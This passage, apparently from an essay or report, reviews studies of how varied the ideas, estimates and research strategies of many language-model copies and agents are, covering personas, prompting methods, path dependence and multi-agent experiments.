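Counting the ideas directly is more useful, and Schaeffer and colleagues did so for the metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". In the new answers, a river appeared in 80.5%, and many rarer comparisons (a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier) made up most of the rest. Some of these came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that settled on one, a river appeared in 85.1%, and there was less variety than if two metaphors had been equally common. In the older answers from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

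This is close to the lopsided case in the previous section, where one approach out of 101 had a probability of 0.9. Of a hundred copies, most would write about rivers and a few would find something else. The case is unusually bad, since time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The long tail helps an operator with many copies, because the other ideas turn up without any change to the model, although they do so slowly.

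Schaeffer and colleagues raise two more objections. First, 50 answers drawn at random from all 1,250 would come from about 22 models, so the observed eight lies between complete separation and complete mixing, and nobody knows what number a set of truly different writers would give. Second, they doubt that min-p adds diversity at all. They re-examined human ratings that min-p's developers had collected and found no advantage over ordinary sampling. If they are right, we can learn little from the min-p result about other ways of sampling.

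Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps most would still do so if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Four thousand research ideas

Generating research ideas is closer to invention than producing a metaphor, a request that invites a quick, conventional answer. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8, a threshold they chose by reading pairs of ideas. About 200 of the 4,000, or 5%, were not duplicates. Non-duplicates became rarer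 with each batch, and their total eventually levelled off.

The model repeated itself even though it had more help than a single fixed prompt would give. Each request included ten papers drawn at random from a list of relevant ones, along with the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them.

The counting method probably makes the result look somewhat worse than it was. Si and colleagues compared each idea with all the earlier ones, including those they had already rejected as duplicates, so an idea quite unlike any of the 200 could still count as a duplicate if it resembled a rejected one. The share of new ideas from any source, human or not, would also fall as the number of earlier ideas to compare them with grew. The 0.8 here isn't comparable to the 0.8 in *Artificial Hivemind* because the two studies used different embedding models.

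Although the model repeated itself, expert reviewers rated its best ideas as more novel than ideas that researchers had written for the study, so a model can produce good ideas even if it keeps repeating them.

Two studies from 2026 bear on this result, though neither repeated the count. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* gave language models a reconstruction of what a research team could have known before writing a real paper, and asked them to propose an idea of their own. Their proposals covered a substantially narrower range of research types than the real papers did, which agrees with Si and colleagues.

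The results from Terwiesch and colleagues are more encouraging for using many copies. As they increased the number of product ideas from 100 to 1,000, the ideas covered more of the range, with no sign of levelling off, and came close to the coverage of the human ideas. The model still had difficulty reaching some parts of the range that people had explored. The difference from Si and colleagues could come from the task, since there may be more cheap products for students than ways to prompt a language model. It could also come from the measure or from stopping at 1,000 ideas. The ceiling of 200 is therefore better read as a result for one model, one kind of topic and one threshold than as a general limit.

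A single model can also repeat one peculiar kind of idea. When Terwiesch and colleagues compared several models, o3-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, produced the least varied ideas and kept proposing desk organisers.

### Estimates and judgments

When a task has a known answer, researchers can measure how much error the copies share. The two studies that illustrated the effective-number formula in the previous section also show why more randomness doesn't help much.

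Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 rough-estimate questions, known as Fermi problems. They found that thirty estimates were worth about 1.1 independent ones. The correlation of 0.906 between copies came from the model's average error on each question. After they subtracted that average, the correlation between the errors of two copies in the same team was close to zero (−0.010 to 0.032).

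A team of thirty copies typically had 1.7% less error than a single copy. If the copies' answers had been right on average on every question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which shifted its answers towards about a million, but this pattern explains only about a sixth of the error the copies shared.

Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers of four of the models more varied. The middle half of a team's answers typically spanned a factor of 1.3 at the lower temperature and 2.7 at the higher one, but the error of the team's average changed by about 1% at most.

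Zhang and Martinez used seven open models at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, and found that ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. On the balanced half of the test, the intraclass correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so any number of judgments would have been worth at most two independent ones. Model size made no clear difference, as the two most consistent judges under the standard prompt were a very small model and one of the largest.

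Both studies tested estimates and judgments, not inventions. Their questions have one right answer, whereas an open problem may have many solutions, so a bias towards one of them may do no harm. The models were also fairly small, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off extended reasoning. With it on, copies might have found and corrected an error.

A wider spread wouldn't have helped much on the Fermi problems, even in a search, where only the best attempt counts. The shared errors had a standard deviation of about 2.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 400. When every copy's answer is too low by a factor of 400, a spread of a factor of only 2.7 rarely brings even the best of them near the truth.

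## Different prompts and personas

Changing the prompt can change which token is most likely, which changing the temperature never does. The model computes its scores from the whole context, so it often ranks the tokens differently when the text changes. If a request for a new use for old tyres begins "You are a village shoemaker", sandals may become the most likely answer and playgrounds a rare one.

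With different prompts, isolated copies can also do better than independent attempts with the same average chance of success, which copies with a single prompt can at best match. Suppose that each copy has its own prompt and therefore its own chance, p₁ for one copy, p₂ for the next and so on. The chance that all N fail is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

For a given average chance of success, the product of the copies' chances of failure is largest when all the chances are equal. Two copies that each succeed 50% of the time will both fail 25% of the time. If one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, they will both fail only 9% of the time. Varying the prompts therefore never hurts a search, as long as the new prompts don't lower the average chance of success.

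How much it helps depends on how far the prompts move the copies apart. Most of the evidence comes from personas.

### Knowledge partitioning and fixation

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Brucks and Toubia of Columbia Business School, gives the fullest account, using two concepts from research on human creativity. Knowledge partitioning means that each person holds a different small part of human knowledge, so people start from different places. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might think of a hiking app that follows seasonal bird migration, and a software engineer who hates exercise might think of turning workouts into a game. Fixation is the pull of early ideas on later ones from the same person or session.

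A language model learns from the writing of both birdwatchers and engineers, but training fits a single distribution to all of it, and every new session starts from there. Within a session, a model can also fixate on its earlier ideas, because each idea becomes part of the context for the next one.

Deng and colleagues treat a persona as a sampling cue that directs a session to one region of the model's knowledge without giving it anyone's talent. On this view, a persona doesn't need to be creative. Famous innovators might even make poor personas, because people write about them together and in similar terms, so their names may direct sessions to neighbouring regions.

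To test this, the researchers asked people and GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each, given one at a time with their own earlier ideas visible. They recruited 121 people online and excluded 22 who had spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, where they may have consulted a chatbot. They compared the remaining 99 people with 99 separate GPT-4o sessions in each of three conditions. In the default condition, GPT-4o had no persona. In the creative condition, it played a different fitness entrepreneur in each session, such as the founder of Lululemon. In the ordinary condition, it played a person drawn at random for each session from a public collection of invented people, such as a prize-winning ink chemist or a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

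GPT-4o then sorted every idea by health goal (nine categories), psychological need (nine) and product form (ten), which allows 810 combinations. A portable set of dumbbells for travellers, for example, falls under strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

| Source of ideas | Distinct combinations in all ideas | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per further idea |
|---|---|---|---|
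| People | 208 | 14.3 | 1.02 |
| Default sessions | 89 | 8.7 | 1.02 |
| Creative personas | 164 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 14.1 | 0.88 |

The default sessions covered fewer than half as many combinations as the people did. To find out why, Deng and colleagues looked at first ideas separately. A session has no earlier ideas to fixate on when it produces its first one, so the spread of first ideas shows how far apart the sessions start. The researchers repeatedly picked ten people or ten sessions at random and counted the categories that their first ideas covered. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, one for each dimension. People covered far more categories than default sessions did, and sessions given ordinary personas covered nearly as many as people.

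Within a session, people and default GPT-4o were equally fixated. Both added about one new category, out of a possible three, with each further idea. The human advantage therefore seems to come almost entirely from where people start. Ordinary personas made fixation worse, probably because the persona stays in the context and influences all ten ideas.

A hundred people with different narrow interests could produce the same collection of first ideas as a hundred copies that all draw from one broad distribution, so the spread of first ideas can't distinguish the two groups. Similarly, the stubborn inventors and the even-handed copies in the example of 101 approaches had the same 63% chance. Later ideas are more informative, because somebody with narrow interests stays near the starting point. The ordinary personas did this too, so they resemble separate people in that respect and share the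 disadvantages.

The advantage of ordinary people over famous innovators is also uncertain, because the innovators were all entrepreneurs from one industry, while the ordinary people had a wide range of backgrounds. The result is good evidence that a varied set of personas beats a narrow one, but a set of famous chefs, generals and composers might have done just as well.

### Listing first and revising afterwards

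If personas spread the starting points but increase fixation, combining them with a remedy for fixation should help more than personas alone. The second study used a list-then-revise prompt, which the researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. The model lists ten short titles, makes them bolder and more different from one another, and then describes the products. Short titles leave less text in the context for the model to imitate in later ideas.

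Deng and colleagues compared 83 people or sessions per condition because they had only 83 usable human participants for the new procedure. With this prompt, default sessions produced 152 combinations, up from 85 but still fewer than the 196 people produced. Ordinary personas with the same prompt produced 240, 22% more than people did. People who followed a similar procedure produced 184, slightly fewer than people who didn't, and were about equally fixated.

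The sessions with the new prompt wrote all ten ideas at once, whereas people in the human benchmark gave one idea at a time. When the model wrote its ideas one by one and then revised them, the gain was much smaller. Default sessions rose only from 85 to 103 combinations, and personas from 190 to 203. Much of the benefit probably comes from listing titles before elaborating any of them. An agent that works for days can't easily plan everything as short titles, so it may stay more fixated than these sessions.

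Fixation can affect correctness as well as variety. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models with wrong answers in their context. GPT-4.1's success rate on a spatial problem from a clean start was only weakly related to its success rate after such errors. The relation was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A copy that has made an early mistake may therefore fail at a problem that a fresh copy would solve.

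### Newer models and other measures

Deng and colleagues repeated both studies with gemini-3.1-pro-preview and the reasoning model gpt-5.6-sol. Default sessions were again the least varied. Ordinary personas with the list-then-revise prompt again covered more combinations than people did (274 and 263, compared with 208).

The default sessions of gpt-5.6-sol began with very similar ideas. Ten of their first ideas covered only 4.2 categories on average, and the minimum is three, when all ten fall into the same combination. Over all ten ideas, the sessions covered 68 combinations, compared with 89 for GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues describe the problem as growing and suggest that later training may be concentrating models on one preferred opening. However, Gemini's first ideas covered 9.1 categories, slightly more than GPT-4o's, so the evidence for a trend comes from a single model, which they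 ran at low reasoning effort.

Personas still raised the first-idea score on gpt-5.6-sol, to about 13 categories, but the kind of persona mattered less. Entrepreneur and ordinary-person personas produced almost equally varied first ideas. Over the whole set, ordinary-person personas still produced somewhat more combinations, 198 compared with 172.

The researchers sorted ideas into categories because they distrust embedding similarity. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because the wording differed, while a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, partly because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. If people vary their wording more than models do, embedding similarity will exaggerate how much more diverse people's ideas are.

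Their own check supports this for one of the two embedding measures. In matched sets of 100 ideas, they divided the gap between people and default GPT-4o by the typical variation from set to set. The result was 5.0 to 6.8 for the three category measures. It was 16.4 for the embedding measure based on each idea's similarity to the average idea, but 4.6 for the one that groups near-duplicates, lower than for any category measure. In the rephrasing test by Terwiesch and colleagues, most of the gap remained after the ideas were put into a common writing style, which also suggests that wording explains only part of it.

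Whether the model overtook people also depends on the measure. On the similarity-to-average measure, people stayed ahead of every model in every condition. None of these measures shows whether the extra combinations contain better products.

### Why some personas help and others don't

An earlier study found much smaller benefits from personas. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) used 35 prompting strategies to have GPT-4 generate ideas for student products under $50, and measured the average similarity within sets of 100 ideas, where lower scores mean more variety. Ideas from students scored 0.243, and GPT-4's ideas scored 0.377 with the basic prompt. Telling the model to be Steve Jobs gave 0.368, an "extremely creative entrepreneur" 0.348, and Elon Musk 0.385, which was worse than using no persona. Giving the model a *Harvard Business Review* article on brainstorming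 didn't help either.

These results fit the idea of a sampling cue quite well. Each set of 100 ideas used one persona throughout, so every idea moved to the same new region. Ideas generated with a Steve Jobs persona may differ from the default ideas, but they don't differ much from one another.

The list-then-revise prompt came closest to the students, at 0.255. Meincke and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4 for this prompt, which may account for some of the gain. In sessions that ran to about 1,200 ideas, the prompt's advantage disappeared after roughly 750. They estimated from the rate of repeats that the basic prompt could yield about 3,700 different ideas and the list-then-revise prompt about 4,700. Ideas from different prompts overlapped little, so an operator could gain more by pooling several prompts than by perfecting one.

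Two years later, Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o a different student persona in each of 20 sessions, such as a nursing student on night shifts. This closed about four-fifths of the diversity gap to human ideas. Giving each session a different design constraint, such as folding flat to fit an envelope, closed about three-fifths. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet changed the prompt's text at least as much but closed only 7% of the gap. The added text apparently has to suggest something about the task to help much.

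Stranger personas, such as falconers, Mars colonists and a sentient cloud, didn't help further. They moved the ideas away from human ones, but the ideas then clustered in new places.

In the same paper, ideas were much more alike when each session produced just one from the basic prompt than when sessions wrote long lists (a diversity score of 0.452 against 0.679). When writing a list, the model can avoid ideas it has already written, whereas a hundred fresh copies can all begin with the same one. Meincke and colleagues had noticed that the most common products, such as a collapsible laundry hamper, tended to appear early in a session.

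Varied personas do not always make a model's ideas more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Boussioux and others in which people used GPT-4 to find business ideas for reusing materials. In all four comparisons, ideas from random personas were more similar to one another than ideas without personas. In one comparison, average similarity was 0.56 with personas and 0.465 without. The reason is unclear, but *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that detailed instructions override the persona and lead to similar responses, which may explain the result. It also found that elaborate personas gave no meaningfully greater variety than simple ones.

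Choosing a set of personas is a separate problem from writing each one. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) argues that the personas that best represent a population don't necessarily produce the widest range of ideas. A representative sample contains many similar people, and an operator looking for ideas may prefer to replace most of them with outliers.

### New knowledge or a new starting point

In one sense, a hundred personas don't amount to a hundred inventors, because a prompt adds nothing to what the weights contain. A copy playing an ink chemist, for example, can't remember a failed experiment that nobody wrote up, as a real chemist might.

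But a copy may fail to use knowledge or good judgment that it has. A persona could lead it to use what default copies almost never do, and in practice this might be as good as new knowledge. Tests of accuracy help show how often personas do this.

Results from testing personas are mostly discouraging. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert personas lowered scores in all four subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The personas did improve ratings of written answers on several kinds of task, including writing and extracting information. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), GPT-4o forecast economic figures with and without detailed persona descriptions, and the typical errors differed by a statistically insignificant 0.01 percentage points.

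Context can still make knowledge easier or harder to reach. *Who's Asking?* (2025) varied the description of the person asking but not the model's own role. On biomedical questions, an unrelated description reduced models' accuracy by up to 55% of its usual level, while a related one improved accuracy for almost all models. This is a reason for caution about the proviso at the start of this section, because irrelevant personas may make copies' attempts more varied but lower their average chance of success.

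Accuracy alone doesn't settle the matter for a group, since personas could be equally accurate on average and still make different mistakes. To see what different mistakes would be worth, split the variation in the copies' errors into a share a that comes from the weights, a share b that comes from the persona and a share c that comes from random draws, with a + b + c = 1. If K personas each have n copies, the variance of their average is

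a + b/K + c/(Kn).

More copies shrink the last term and more personas shrink the middle one, but neither affects *a*. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for agents that extract information from the same source and concludes that varied prompts can't remove errors that all the agents share.

The share a is the correlation between copies with different personas, and it appears to be large. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) had one model check claims against evidence as an advocate, a sceptic and a domain expert. Their errors correlated at 0.86 for the advocate and the expert, 0.65 for the sceptic and the expert, and 0.52 for the sceptic and the advocate. If the three were equally good judges, together they would be worth about 1.3 independent ones. On two of the harder datasets, the correlation between the sceptic and the advocate fell to 0.29 and 0.38, so some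 personas err differently. This difference may not reflect extra knowledge, because a persona that doubts everything may simply reject more claims.

At correlations of this size, different personas can be well worth using for invention even if they barely improve an estimate made by averaging. Suppose that they lower the correlation between a thousand copies' scores from 0.9 to 0.65 without lowering the average score. For averaging, the thousand copies are then equivalent to 1.5 independent attempts instead of 1.1. For finding the best attempt, they are equivalent to about 22 instead of about four.

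The best counter-evidence comes from medicine. In *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026), a single model played five specialists chosen to suit each patient. The specialists proposed diagnoses, challenged one another and voted. On average across four models, a single run missed every accepted diagnosis in 89 of 570 cases, and the panel found at least one in 48 of those 89. With one of these models, the panel also found more of the accepted diagnoses than a majority vote over 35 repeated runs.

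These successes might mean that specialist personas reach knowledge that the plain prompt leaves unused. They might also have simpler causes. A second plain run would have solved some of the 89 cases, because the researchers chose cases that one run had failed, and a majority vote discards the rare suggestions that a hard case needs. In those cases, the panels agreed on about a third of their correct diagnoses only after the specialists had begun to challenge one another, so the discussion contributed to the successes. The smallest model did worse as a panel than alone. Coburn and colleagues attribute this to the model lacking the knowledge needed to resist weak proposals, which personas couldn't make up for.

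On balance, the evidence suggests that a persona provides a different starting point within one shared store of knowledge. That could be enough to solve some hard problems. Suppose default copies almost never try the approach that works, so each has a one in a million chance of success, but one persona in a hundred raises that chance to 20%. A thousand default copies have about a 0.1% chance of at least one success. A thousand copies spread evenly over the hundred personas include ten with the right persona, which raises the chance of at least one success to about 89%. If the solution depends on a fact missing from the weights, however, no persona will raise the chance much, and both groups will almost certainly fail.

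This view also predicts that new personas will add less and less once the existing ones cover the regions the model can reach, and that personas will often share blind spots when they judge one another's proposals. If personas supplied knowledge and judgment as separate people do, each new one should solve some problems that all the others failed to solve, and a varied panel should catch many errors that a uniform panel misses. A direct test would give a thousand different personas one attempt each at problems that a thousand default copies had all failed to solve. Success would show that the default copies had missed solutions the model could reach, while failure on nearly every problem would suggest that the limits lie in the weights.

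Product ideas may be an unusually favourable case for personas, because products meet people's needs and a persona such as a night-shift nurse brings particular needs to mind. The same persona suggests very little about how to prove a theorem. A more useful cue for that task would probably be a method or a starting assumption, such as the research directions that some operators assign to their agents. Choosing one takes some knowledge of which approaches might work.

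## Research agents with separate working histories

Somebody else writes a copy's persona, but an agent that works on a problem for days writes most of its own context. It proposes an idea, runs code to test it, reads the result and decides what to try next. People who expect copies to diverge as they work are relying on this process.

### How small differences compound

Each step of an agent's work depends on the earlier steps, so an early accident can affect everything that follows. *AgentGA* (2026), which describes a system for evolving programs with many agents, gives the example of two runs that start from the same instructions and files. If one happens to open a different file or try a different method first, the two can end up searching in quite different directions. A single run tends to keep refining the direction it started in. This path dependence resembles fixation, but over a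 much longer period.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how soon runs of the same task diverge. They had coding agents attempt 500 software repairs ten times under each combination of three models, two sets of tools and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. Two runs at the same repair often produced different text within the first few percent of their tokens, and these differences grew into different strategies. Runs diverged even at temperature 0, because hardware and software round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Two long runs will therefore almost never be identical in practice.

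But different text doesn't make the runs independent. One agent succeeded on 34.4% of the repairs in a single run, and at least one of five runs succeeded on 52.9%. Five independent attempts with the same average chance would have reached 88%, so by this measure the five runs were equivalent to about 1.8 independent attempts. For a stronger agent, which went from 63.5% with one run to 76.2% with five, the five runs were equivalent to about 1.4. The difficulty of the repairs accounts for part of this shortfall, as it would for human programmers.

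A jar of coloured balls gives a simple model of path dependence. Suppose an agent has two approaches, red and blue, and its jar starts with one ball of each colour. For each experiment, the agent draws a ball at random, tries that approach, puts the ball back and adds ten more of the same colour, because it now has code, notes and partial results for that approach. The first experiment is equally likely to be red or blue, but the second repeats the first with probability 11/12. In the long run, about four agents in five spend more than 90% of their experiments on one approach. (Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn.)

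If each agent has its own jar, about half settle on red and half on blue. The group therefore covers both approaches even though each agent sticks to one, as with the stubborn inventors whose favourites were random.

Two changes, both with counterparts in real teams of agents, would remove this advantage. First, each agent's jar could start with nine red balls and one blue, representing shared weights that favour red. Nine in ten agents would then begin with red, and most of them would stay with it even without communicating. Second, all the agents could draw from a single jar, which is roughly what happens when they build on one another's results. A few early red draws would then pull everyone towards red. If that jar started with one ball of each colour, the correlation between any two experiments would be about 0.83, whichever agents ran them.

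### Eight runs of one agent

The clearest evidence that runs diverge comes from *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same agent eight times on a programming-contest problem that has a score instead of a single right answer. All eight runs started with the same model and no files. Their final best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained even after much more computing.

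To see whether the runs had tried different approaches, the researchers made a map of the programs that the agents submitted. They first rewrote each program as a description of what it does, so that coding style would count for less. Then they repeatedly gave a language model three of these descriptions and asked which of two programs was closer in approach to the third. They placed the programs on the map so that the distances between them fit the answers. On average over five tasks, the map correctly predicted 85% of the answers that the researchers had not used to build it.

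On the contest problem, the eight runs fell into five regions, which Cai and colleagues call idea basins, and each run tended to stay in one region. If each run is assigned to a single region, three of the eight added no new one. The count depends partly on the grouping method, and a second mapping method gave less sharp boundaries. Even so, the runs varied far more than copies do when they write metaphors about time. Nobody has mapped the work of eight human programmers in the same way, so we don't know whether people would have covered more regions.

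As the chats grew long, the software replaced older messages with summaries, but the runs still stayed in their regions. The researchers' remedy starts with four separate agents and continues with the best one. A third of the way through the budget, and again at two thirds, the run splits into four branches, each with a copy of all the files but an empty chat. After a short trial, the highest-scoring branch continues and the others stop.

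On 13 research and engineering tasks, this procedure raised the average normalised score from 0.47 for a single run to 0.78, using the same total compute. Running four separate agents with a quarter of the compute each, and keeping the best result, scored 0.54. Separate histories alone therefore helped only a little when each was shorter.

Normalising rescales the scores on each task so that the lowest result counts as 0 and the highest as 1. A tiny improvement on one task can then count as much as a large one on another. The average rose from 72.59 to 72.81 on one task and doubled on another. Still, the procedure had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks, so the benefit doesn't come from one or two lucky cases.

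Cai and colleagues also tested the parts of the procedure separately on 11 tasks. A single run scored 0.45. Clearing the chat alone raised the score to 0.55, branching alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. Since clearing the chat helped by itself, part of what keeps a run stuck must be in its chat.

The files also seem to keep runs from moving to new regions. In one run on a shape-packing task, three of the four branches stayed where they were even though their chats were empty. The fourth moved to a new region with its first submission, jumping about ten times as far as any single run had moved in one step at that stage. On the second version of the map, the jump was only about two and a half times as far. The run finished with 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs.

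How much runs differ also depends on how hard the problem is. Cai and colleagues argue that runs should differ most on problems at the edge of an agent's ability, because every run finds the same solution to an easy problem and every run fails at one that is far too hard. They tested this with three smaller models on logic problems of adjustable size. Scores varied most when a model scored about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver.

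Many open problems are presumably near that edge, which is encouraging for running many copies. But a score with a minimum and maximum can vary most in the middle of its range, so the same pattern could appear even if every run used the same approach.

### The same first choice

Accidents can separate agents only if the agents don't all make the same important choice first. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model all started work on a game at the same moment. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and give it any name, but 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

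The pattern extended beyond names. Agents asked to write short fiction on any subject repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, the researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half chose either a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself, even though the agents could have talked to one another and divided up the possibilities. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they'll have different backgrounds and won't all use the same model.

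When copies of a model choose the same training data, that choice can shape all their later work. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents 104 hours to train a small language model that had only been pretrained. Each agent had eight graphics processors, a one-sentence goal and no research advice. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public collection of worked reasoning as their main source of data. It supplied between 76% and 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. Over the whole campaign, the agents looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets and used 27.

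At that point the agents had not written notes for one another or exchanged trained models. They began doing both at hour 15.8, after the operator told them that the result would be based on the team's submission. But they could already read one another's files, and the records give only twelve-hour totals for those reads, so one agent might have copied another's choice in the first hour. A simpler explanation is that all four started with the same knowledge of which datasets were good and made the same choice without copying.

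The choice was hard to reverse. At hour 36, one agent noticed that all the team's models depended on the same collection and trained a new model on other data. The new model scored about 55, below the team's best of about 62, so the agent dropped it. A second alternative failed in the same way.

We can't tell from this whether the original choice was a mistake. Each alternative got one round of experiments, while four agents had already spent a day and a half improving models built on the main collection. No agent compared two data sources under otherwise equal conditions. An approach with a head start can keep outperforming an alternative that would eventually have been better.

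The team's final model still beat the version the model's developer had released, scoring 67.3 compared with 66.5. But the best score reached 60 within the first day and rose by only about seven points in the remaining three days. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the clearest limit they observed was the number of different ideas the agents tried.

### Twenty analysts with the same data

Data analysis leaves more room for variety, because it involves many choices with no obvious best answer. In an earlier study, 73 human teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent completed 20 runs with the same prompt and no memory of the other runs. The researchers compared these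 runs with the work of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

Claude Code tried 53 statistical models per run on average, Codex 18 and the human teams 16. To compare two models, the researchers listed the choices behind each, such as the countries, survey years and method of estimation. They measured similarity as the number of choices common to both models divided by the number found in at least one. The median similarity was 0.70 between two Codex models, but about 0.45 between two Claude Code models or two human ones. By this measure, the Claude Code runs were as varied as the human teams and the Codex runs were much more uniform. The paper's claim that Codex matches human diversity seems to be based mainly on the number of models.

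This measure can't fully separate variety between runs from variety within each run. If every Claude Code run worked through the same wide range of options, two models picked at random would usually look different, but 20 runs would cover little more than one run. On some choices, the runs were clearly more alike than the human teams. A quarter of the teams included Eastern Europe, but only two Claude Code runs and one Codex run did.

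The agents supported the hypothesis about as often as the human teams did. Two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs supported it, compared with eight of the 72 human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues then changed the prompt to ask for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. With this prompt, 18 of the 20 Claude Code runs supported it, although their estimates had hardly changed. Only five of the 20 Codex runs did. A shared instruction can therefore lead nearly all the copies of one agent to the same conclusion, even if their analyses differ.

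### What agents do with one another's results

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) studied agents that started alone and then saw more and more of one another's work. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for one investment fund and six hypotheses about how its market had changed. They isolated the agents because, in trial runs without isolation, some had found and copied the others' files.

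The 150 isolated agents disagreed, but much of the disagreement came from a few choices. On the trend in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points, so the estimates fell into roughly two groups. On some of the other hypotheses, the most influential choice explained much less of the variation, but overall the agents used a narrower range of methods than human teams had.

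Next, the agents revised their reports after written criticism from other agents, and the spread hardly changed. Finally, they saw the five highest-rated reports, and the spread collapsed. Gao and Xiao attribute most of this change to imitation. These results suggest that the spread depends on the kind of communication. An agent can answer criticism while keeping its own method, but a highly rated report gives it another method to copy.

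Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar collapse on their rough-estimate questions. Five copies of a model answered separately and then saw one another's answers in two further rounds. The spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the typical error of the team's answer only went from 2.25 to 2.23 orders of magnitude. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended up giving the same number on half of the questions. Someone who saw only the last round could easily mistake this agreement for evidence that the answer was right. (A software fault showed some agents a wrong number in about a fifth of the teams, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

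*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in group idea generation mainly to how the agents are connected, rather than to any weakness of the model. On this account, the agents lose variety because they all draw on the same material. This fits the last two experiments well, but it can't be the whole explanation, since 150 isolated agents produced only about two opinions on trading volume.

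Sharing also spreads discoveries, which is its purpose in the theory of the collective brain. One agent in Athanor noticed that its model often got stuck repeating itself when the model always chose the most likely token. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't fix this, because the practice answers used random sampling and rarely got stuck. The agent changed the procedure so that a quarter of the practice answers always used the most likely token instead. With this change and a new set of practice problems, its model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. All four agents were using the change within six hours.

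Because the four agents had separate histories, one of them found something the others had not, and sharing gave it to the rest. The models that one agent trained alone reached 61.7, while averaging the weights of models from different agents reached 65.5. From hour 21 onwards, every new best model combined the work of several agents. But their lines of work also merged, and by hour 84 all four were refining versions of the same model. Of the 32 models that the team evaluated after that, 28 contained training by all four agents.

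### A swarm that looks for software flaws

Anthropic compared shared and separate work more directly by having agents search for security flaws in software. In one arrangement, 45 agents with identical prompts searched 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. In the other, the researchers assigned each agent a different part of the code, and the agents worked without contact.

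With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. The swarm also produced about four times as many tokens (27 million versus 6.5 million). The separate agents were instructed to look in the core directories, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside them. Within those directories, the two arrangements found a similar number of flaws per token.

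The swarm found 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, and missed the other nine despite its much longer search. It also found flaws that they didn't. The comparison can't show whether the forum caused the difference, because the swarm also had more tokens and could search anywhere.

Still, the forum evidently didn't make the agents all do the same thing. The swarm kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, and its agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of search.

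One possible reason is that a flaw counts only once. An agent that reads about a flaw another agent has already reported has a reason to look elsewhere, whereas a leaderboard that ranks methods by score gives agents a reason to copy high-scoring methods. This explanation would also fit Sutskever's point about competition, if agents get no credit for repeating each other. Anthropic didn't test it.

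### Giving each agent its own direction

An operator can also try to keep agents from exploring the same ideas by giving them different starting points. Two experiments by overlapping groups of researchers at Anthropic reached opposite results.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker, less accurate one. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it closes between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The best team of agents reached 0.97 in five days.

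Each agent in one team received a different, deliberately vague research direction, while those in the other team received none. Agents in both teams could share findings and code. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few kinds of method, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers.

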